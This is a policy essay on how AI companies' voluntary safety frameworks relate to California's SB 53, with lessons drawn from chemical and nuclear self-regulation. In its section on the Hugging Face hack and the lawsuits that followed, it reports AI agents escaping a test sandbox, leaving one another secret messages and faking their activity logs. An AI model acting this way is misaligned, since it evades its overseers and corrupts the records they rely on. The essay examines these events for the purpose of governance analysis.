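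Google had a similar dispute in February 2026. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". That month it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on this newer model.

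Each company said that the rule didn't cover the case, and neither admitted to breaking a rule. Under a voluntary framework, the company has the final say on what its rules cover. A binding law ought to give that decision to someone else.

### One company, two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to SB 53 by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework that May.

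The companies say that the laws' requirements can differ from their own policies. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. It wants the framework to develop along with the science, use its own definition of catastrophe, and leave out the laws' thresholds for computing power. This is reasonable because a company working under several laws can't easily fit all their definitions into one policy.

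OpenAI's two documents differ in more than their definitions, however.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that speeds up AI research | Also radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation of people, and loss of control |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers for weapons, hacking and loss of control; no tiers for manipulation |
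| Safeguards | Required before release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI knows which safeguards would be enough | Fitted to each model, with no list for any tier |
| Changes | SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to explain them | OpenAI must publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days |

OpenAI's compliance document covers more dangers but commits the company to weaker responses. In it, OpenAI doesn't repeat the promise to halt development at the highest threshold, describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and says it "may" consult outside experts.

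Safety staff and executives at OpenAI can propose updates to the compliance document, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. In this respect, the compliance document is harder to change quietly than a voluntary one.

The document that binds OpenAI in California also serves as the public summary of the framework the company needs under the EU's code. The EU's AI Office receives the full version. If that version contains more specific promises, California can't enforce them.

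Gallagher objects that nobody can enforce the detailed promises in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The state can enforce the company's compliance document, but she describes it as much less detailed, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. This could become a practical problem in 2028, when auditors in Illinois begin checking whether developers follow the frameworks they publish under that state's law.

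Her objection is weaker when applied to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Even if Anthropic had named its voluntary policy as its framework under SB 53, it could still have changed the policy as long as it published its reasons, and it published them anyway. Which document a company names as its framework matters more between revisions, when the company might break a promise that is still in its policy.

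#### Why an honest company might write a thin document

Suppose a company makes 40 specific safety promises and intends to keep them all. Each has a 2 percent chance of being broken in a given year because, say, a tester falls ill or a report goes out late. If these slips are independent, the company has a 55 percent chance of breaking at least one promise that year. If its compliance document contains only ten of the promises, the chance of a violation falls to 18 percent, even if the company goes on doing all 40 things.

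A good lawyer would probably recommend the shorter document. The fines are small for companies this size, so their lawyers may worry more about how a finding of illegality would affect other lawsuits and negotiations with customers.

### The alleged violations of SB 53

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. OpenAI denies it, and no court has ruled on the accusations.

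The first allegation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that its framework required the disputed safeguards only if the model could work independently for long periods. Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks without help.

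OpenAI's position is weaker because it clarified the rule in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the rule ambiguous. The indirect tests might still have produced the correct result for the model.

Three months later OpenAI published its compliance document. It may have wanted fewer disputes of this kind, but it also had to meet the EU's August deadline.

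The second set of allegations concerns that new document. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI had written that it would use its risk tiers to assess models for four kinds of danger, but it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Instead, it reported results under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53 and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach.

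OpenAI has a partial defense because it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never explicitly promised to publish the tier it chose. It also has no tiers for manipulation. The allegation about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Either OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and left the result out of its report, or it skipped a step in its own procedure.

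OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for hacking under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. A company whose tests were only for show would have avoided such an unwelcome result, so the framework evidently had some effect. The compliance document may not have had any. This resembles the case of the bank that ran one risk model for its own decisions and another for its regulator.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

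OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody was hurt and the damage wasn't catastrophic. The law does cover some deception by models even when it hurts nobody, but not during a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this exception applied to the hack, because the models escaped while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability.

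A prosecutor could dispute that reading. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or deceive the company. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI hadn't designed its test to bring out that kind of deception, but would still have to show that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

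A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because the 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. A company that doesn't watch its models closely has less to report, which is a good argument for the monitoring duty that OpenAI later asked California to add.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED soon after the hack that he still considered the law strong. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

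### What California has done about it

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His staff were also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

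The suit by the California Attorney General's Office relies on older laws. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies.

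Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If this is right, a researcher using OpenAI's public documents would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Wang and colleagues had to rely on the same kind of evidence.

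In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said Bonta was singling out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. But in his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

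Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could also count violations differently, such as by the number of misled customers, and reach a far larger figure. The bigger threat to OpenAI is probably Bonta's request that the court order it to change how it tests models and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

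Bonta may have turned to the older laws partly because a fine is SB 53's only penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. It may also be easier to prove that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards than that it broke a compliance document with few firm promises.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups have also sued under California's unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They list other incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property,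 which may be difficult for groups that weren't themselves hacked.

No penalty under SB 53 is known as of early December 2026, and neither is any amendment to it, despite OpenAI's request in August.

### Hollowing out or legal caution

A company may leave its demanding promises out of its enforceable compliance document and put them in a separate one. If it then stops honoring them, it has hollowed out the law. A cautious company also separates them but keeps honoring them, so the existence of two documents doesn't show which kind of company wrote them.

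Legal caution explains much of what Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, since their lawyers would understandably not want a promise to halt development in a document that a prosecutor can enforce. Both companies also continued to take some burdensome precautions that their compliance documents don't clearly require. For example, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI paused its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained internet access.

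Caution explains the missing risk tiers much less well. A company that wrote a short, careful document to avoid breaking the law should follow it exactly. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released three models in four months without doing so. More likely, the people deciding on those launches worked from the Preparedness Framework and paid little attention to the short document. That would be box-ticking, although it wouldn't show that OpenAI's safety work was poor.

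The evidence therefore suggests both caution and neglect. Caution shaped what the companies wrote, and OpenAI, at least, then neglected what it had written. It is too early to tell whether the law is also weakening the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic weakened its policy two months after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons Karnofsky gave were about rivals and the downsides of a pause. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face hack. Both companies might have done the same even if California had not passed the law.

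Researchers could test this by tracking the promises a company left out of its compliance document. For example, a voluntary framework might contain 50 specific promises, of which the compliance document repeats 20. If the company kept 27 of the other 30 before the law and 26 two years later, it was probably just being cautious when it left them out. If the number fell to 12, the law may have given it an excuse to treat them as optional. Researchers would need to make the same comparison at developers too small for SB 53's heaviest duties, because competition could have weakened everyone's promises over the same period.

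They would also need information from inside the companies, and the lawsuits might help them get it. Bonta's lawyers can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the records of its launch decisions. If the records for GPT-6 Astra include a dated loss-of-control assessment that led someone to change a safeguard, OpenAI followed its procedure and failed only to publish the result. If its staff wrote the assessment after the Midas Project complained, OpenAI launched the model without one.

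## Which features predict real adoption and which predict box-ticking

Court records may eventually show whether OpenAI followed its own procedure for one model. Researchers who study chemical companies have had better evidence for decades. Since 1987 US factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year, and regulators keep records of which plants break air-pollution rules. Economists and political scientists have used these records to test whether companies that joined voluntary programs behaved differently from those that didn't.

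### A pledge with no penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that such codes have emerged in industries that the public and the government see as unsafe or untrustworthy.

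The chemical industry's US trade association started its Responsible Care program in 1989 and required every member company to join. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't limit how much a company could pollute. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and might have satisfied the code by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

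King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the program with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business.

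Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not clean up faster than other companies after the program began, and in some comparisons they were slower. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer clear. But this test can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

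The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. So the association could have truthfully advertised a large improvement among its members, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the program probably hadn't caused it.

King and Lenox think membership helped heavy polluters hide how much they polluted. Such a firm could join, look like its cleaner rivals, and later cite its membership as evidence that it had taken care. They also mention that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were.

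Other economists, using data from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. If both results are right, a likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbors bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies may have used the program's advice where it also protected their property.

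### What outside certification added

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes impartial evaluation as a mark of effective programs. He also writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, it detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant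 effect.

Certification may have had an effect too small for a study of this size to detect, but these results give reason to doubt that auditors alone can fix a weak program. If the certifiers checked only whether a company had the right management practices, the company could pass without polluting less, which would be the means-ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulations required in the late 1980s, but only 25 percent did by 2002. This is some support for the view that voluntary codes serve as a first draft of regulation, although regulators may have written the same requirements without looking at the industry's codes. By 2002, certifiers were therefore mostly checking things the law already required companies to do.

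### A certificate that seemed to help

ISO 14001 is a standard for managing a facility's effect on the environment, published in 1996 by the International Organization for Standardization. A facility has to review its practices, write a plan, put named people in charge and correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't set a limit on pollution. Getting the certificate costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and keeping it requires an audit every year.

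Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certification by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when each facility was breaking air-pollution rules, and estimated that certification cut the share of time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

Most of that figure comes from a statistical adjustment. The simple averages that Potoski and Prakash report for certified and uncertified facilities differ by only about 1 point. But a simple comparison could mislead, because facilities choose whether to join, and those with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. To correct for this, they first estimated how likely each facility was to join. They assumed that a facility's emissions affect whether it joins but don't directly affect whether it breaks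 the rules. They defend this by pointing out that US air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. The result is believable but depends more on the method than its precision suggests.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain the contrast with Responsible Care, because managers and regulators repeatedly told them so in interviews, but they had no direct test. Another possible explanation is that they measured companies' legal records, which are closer than emissions to what the auditors examined. An auditor who finds an expired permit can get the company to renew it, which improves its legal record, but reducing emissions may require a new production line. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they concluded that members also pollute less on average.

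Companies with the same certificate can differ in how closely they follow the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how closely to follow ISO standards based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected from them. A supplier has more reason to follow the standard between audits if its largest buyer visits the factory than if its buyers only ask for a copy of the certificate.

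### Watching and threatening

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when US companies kept their promises to police themselves. They used records from facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record.

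The result about threats fits poorly with the preemption model, in which companies make useful promises because they fear a law. Short and Toffel explain this by arguing that companies sometimes want to do the right thing, and that heavy-handed enforcement can weaken that motivation. Regulators also presumably threaten the companies they trust least, so it is hard to know how much the threat itself matters.

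It may help to distinguish threatening a company into making a promise from penalizing it for breaking one. A company that promises outside testing because officials left it little choice has reason to do as little as it can, but even one that promised freely may need to know that someone will notice if it stops. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's short account of the research, reports Short's suggestion that activists can provide some of this scrutiny. The Midas Project has scrutinized OpenAI in this way, though it can only compare published documents.

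Short and Toffel's finding about poor records is discouraging for AI governance. If voluntary rules work best at companies that were already fairly careful, they will do the least where a disaster is most likely. Responsible Care had this problem too, since it attracted heavy polluters and had no way to make them improve.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. By the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

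Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that this was a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Even careful operators therefore had a reason to care how other companies trained their staff.

The companies were also linked financially. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear policy, points out that under a US liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plants in effect insure one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so plants have little real choice about joining. His account is an opinion piece, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

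INPO could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees's phrase for this, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's inspectors could see problems that an outsider might miss, but INPO relied on the regulator for penalties it couldn't impose itself.

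The evidence for INPO's success differs in kind from that in the chemical studies. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and other research inside the industry, a good way to learn how an institution works. But INPO covered every US nuclear site, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and improvements after 1979 could also have come from government rules or the shock of the accident. The Project on Government Oversight argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that serious safety problems had persisted for years, that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself, and that the federal regulator lacked the resources or the commitment to do the job.

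The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered a similar institute for oil companies. It noted that an oil company, like a nuclear operator, needs the government's permission to operate, and that its reputation depends on the industry's worst performers (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but US developers need no general license, and AI developers compete harder. Nuclear operators often had regulated local markets, so they had little to lose by telling a rival about a safety improvement. An AI company that shares a testing method may reveal something about its next product.

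### When a punished pledge beats a blanket rule

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied pledges with an evolutionary game, a mathematical model in which more successful strategies become more common. Developers in the model race to dominate a market with AI, and each can be careful or take risks. They can also agree to act safely, and either the other developers or a government punishes anyone who breaks the agreement.

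An invented example shows why the punishment matters. Two companies race for a product worth $100 million. A careful company spends $5 million on safety. A careless one spends nothing on safety and finishes first, but has a 40 percent chance of a failure that costs it the whole prize. If both behave the same way and neither fails, they split the market. The table shows a company's expected earnings.

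| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $45 million | $35 million |
| Company cuts corners | $60 million | $42 million |

Each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were careful than if both cut corners. An unenforced pledge doesn't help, because each company gains $15 million by breaking it while the other keeps it. A guaranteed penalty of $20 million makes breaking the pledge unprofitable. Both companies then have a reason to sign, since each can expect $45 million with the pledge and $42 million without it.

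Han and colleagues compared such pledges with a rule that punishes all risk-taking, and found that the blanket rule could leave society worse off. This may be partly because a blanket penalty slows companies down even when doing so has little benefit. In the example, if the chance of failure were only 1 percent, each company would earn about $50 million when both cut corners, so neither would sign a pledge, and the product would arrive sooner. In the short race that Han and colleagues modeled, voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them led to good outcomes in every scenario they considered.

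The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. The agreements are binding, which Han and colleagues acknowledge makes them closer to enforced regulation than to ordinary soft law. Someone also has to detect violations. In the example, if outsiders discover only one violation in twenty, the penalty must be $300 million to deter as much as a $15 million penalty that is sure to be imposed. California's maximum fine for a single violation is a tiny fraction of that $300 million.

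The example also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a failure would cost the public $10 billion, even a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $100 million, but the companies would still earn more by not signing. Voluntary agreements work well when companies bear most of the cost of their own failures, but much less well for catastrophes that mainly harm other people.

### Seven features

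These cases suggest seven features that make a voluntary rule more likely to change conduct, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

- **Outsiders can check what the company does.** A company can't quietly abandon a practice that others can see. Short and Toffel provide the best evidence, and banking offers a partial exception, since exposure alone did little to change Thai banks' accounts.
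- **The duty is precise.** A clear standard makes it harder for a company to redefine compliance afterwards. Responsible Care had no emissions limits, and its members did not clean up faster than other companies. Banks' daily backtesting shows what a more precise standard can look like.
- **Inspectors have access.** They can find problems that never reach a published document. Potoski and Prakash's results support this feature, but the studies of certification under Responsible Care do not, so access probably helps only if inspectors examine the right things.
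- **Breaking the rule has a credible penalty.** Han and colleagues show how this can make a promise worth keeping, and Christmann and Taylor found that companies responded to penalties they expected from customers.
- **One company's failure hurts the others.** This gives careful companies a reason to police careless ones, as Rees describes among nuclear operators.
- **The practice is cheap or profitable.** A company then has less reason to evade it. Potoski and Prakash argue that ISO 14001's good name helps to persuade companies to bear its costs.
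- **The company can't weaken the rule alone.** Otherwise it can remove a duty just as the duty becomes inconvenient. None of these studies tests this directly. The main reason to include it is Anthropic's revision of its own pause commitment.

A rule that nobody can change would also cause trouble, because AI safety tests go out of date quickly. King's list of what effective programs share includes a forum for discussing and revising the rules. It therefore matters who has to agree to a change. If a company must persuade outside experts that a test no longer works, it can still replace the test, but it can't drop it just because the result would delay a launch.

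### What helps a practice spread can make it empty

Low cost mainly helps a practice spread, while penalties and inspections mainly get companies to carry out what they adopted. But penalties and inspections can also discourage companies from joining. Potoski and Prakash describe a worry among companies considering ISO 14001 that an auditor might uncover violations that regulators could then punish.

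Vague wording predicts box-ticking, because companies can sign without changing what they do. Suppose twelve AI companies would promise "appropriate" outside testing, but only two of them would test more than they do now. Suppose also that five would promise four weeks of outside testing, and four of them would increase their testing to meet it. The stricter pledge would change twice as many companies, but a government that counts signatures would still prefer the vague one.

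Responsible Care favored broad membership. It admitted companies with poor records and let each improve at "the pace that's right for them", as an association publication put it. That made it easy to join but made membership a poor guide to which companies were clean.

A practice can also lose commercial value as it spreads. Potoski and Prakash point out that if every company belongs to a program, membership no longer distinguishes anyone. The first AI company to publish a safety framework could use it to attract cautious customers. When twelve companies have one, a customer has to read them all to learn which is best, and few customers will. Companies therefore get less reward for writing a better one.

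Close oversight can help a voluntary practice spread and also make companies follow it. In Potoski and Prakash's study, facilities that regulators inspected more often were more likely to seek certification, and Short and Toffel found that close monitoring made companies keep their promises. Laws protecting companies from punishment for problems found in their own audits had no clear effect on whether they sought certification. If the same holds for AI, governments might get more from inspecting companies regularly than from offering them legal protection.

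### Four AI practices

The table applies the seven features to four practices, as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Published frameworks | Model evaluations | Incident reporting | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check? | The text, but rarely its use | Only if the company gives access | Mainly when someone outside is affected | Hardly at all |
| Precise duty? | Mostly no | More in the EU code than in state law | Clear deadlines, narrow definitions | Mostly no |
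| Inspectors with access? | Illinois auditors from 2028 | Invited testers and the EU | No routine inspection in California | Few |
| Credible penalty? | Small in the states, large in the EU | Small in the states, large in the EU | Small in the states, large in the EU | Small in the states, large in the EU |
| Shared exposure? | Weak | Weak | Some, through the industry's reputation | Some, if a thief misuses the model |
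| Cheap or profitable? | Cheap | Cheap until a result delays a launch | Cheap to file, embarrassing to admit | Profitable against ordinary thieves, costly against states |
| Who can weaken it? | The company | Mostly the company | Legislators and regulators | Mostly the company |

Published safety frameworks have most of the features that help a practice spread, but few of those that prevent box-ticking. By the end of 2028, nearly every large developer covered by the state laws will probably have a framework, but fewer than half of the documents they publish to comply with those laws will probably name a test result that would stop a release. Voluntary frameworks commonly include conditions for halting a release. If most compliance documents also include specific conditions, the list of features is missing something important, such as pressure from employees.

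Outside evaluations should lead to many small fixes and few long delays. For example, when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI repaired the flaw it found within days. The prediction would be wrong if outside findings delayed at least a quarter of major frontier releases by a month or more from now through 2028. Researchers could check this only if developers published their planned launch dates after release, or if auditors recorded them.

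Incident reports will probably mostly cover events that someone outside the company discovered or could have discovered. If an escaped agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim may complain, but if an agent deceives its developer in a closed test, only the developer has a record of it. This prediction would be wrong if audits or lawsuits showed that companies also reported most of their purely internal incidents. A company that improves its monitoring will probably also report more incidents the following year, even if its models behave better, so officials shouldn't treat a rising count as proof that safety is declining.

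Protection of model weights is an unusual case because companies have their own reasons to provide much of it. A thief who copies a model can sell it or use it to compete with its developer, so companies are likely to guard their models fairly well against ordinary criminals, whatever they disclose. Protection against a foreign intelligence service costs much more, and much of its benefit goes to the public. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already let hired attackers test their security under carefully controlled terms. A regulator could use two such teams, one with the resources of a criminal gang and one with those of a state. At most developers, the first team would probably fail and the second would probably succeed. If both fail, companies are protecting the public more than their commercial interest requires.

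Making developers share the cost of one another's failures might strengthen all four practices. A mutual insurance fund, for example, could charge every member more after any member caused a serious accident, and refuse cover to a developer that didn't admit its inspectors. Careful companies would then have a financial reason to expose careless ones. But they might also have a reason to help hide an incident, because revealing it would raise everyone's premiums, so an outside regulator would still need the power to investigate.

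### How far the list can be trusted

The list of seven features rests mainly on three programs: Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and INPO. A different list could fit the same cases. INPO, for example, had expert inspectors, a powerful regulator behind it, few members, limited competition and a recent accident, and we can't tell from its history alone which of these mattered. The statistical studies cover thousands of plants, but they are much better evidence about each program than about what makes programs work in general. King and Lenox make the same point about their own study, calling it a single case.

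Researchers also study programs that lasted. If strict penalties caused some programs to collapse before they produced any data, the surviving programs would understate the risk of penalties. Weak programs that companies abandoned after a year would also be missing from the data. An AI safety pledge could fail because it asks for so much that no company signs, or so little that it is forgotten.

The programs dealt with harms that are easier to measure than AI catastrophes. King and Lenox could count pounds of toxic chemicals, yet they explained only a small part of the differences between plants, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent of the emissions reports. A legislature that wants one could start with facts that companies already know, such as how many days outsiders tested each model before release, how many promised tests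 the company skipped, and how often a result changed a launch date. Publishing those numbers for every large developer would let researchers compare companies that signed a pledge with those that never did, which is how researchers found the weakness of Responsible Care.
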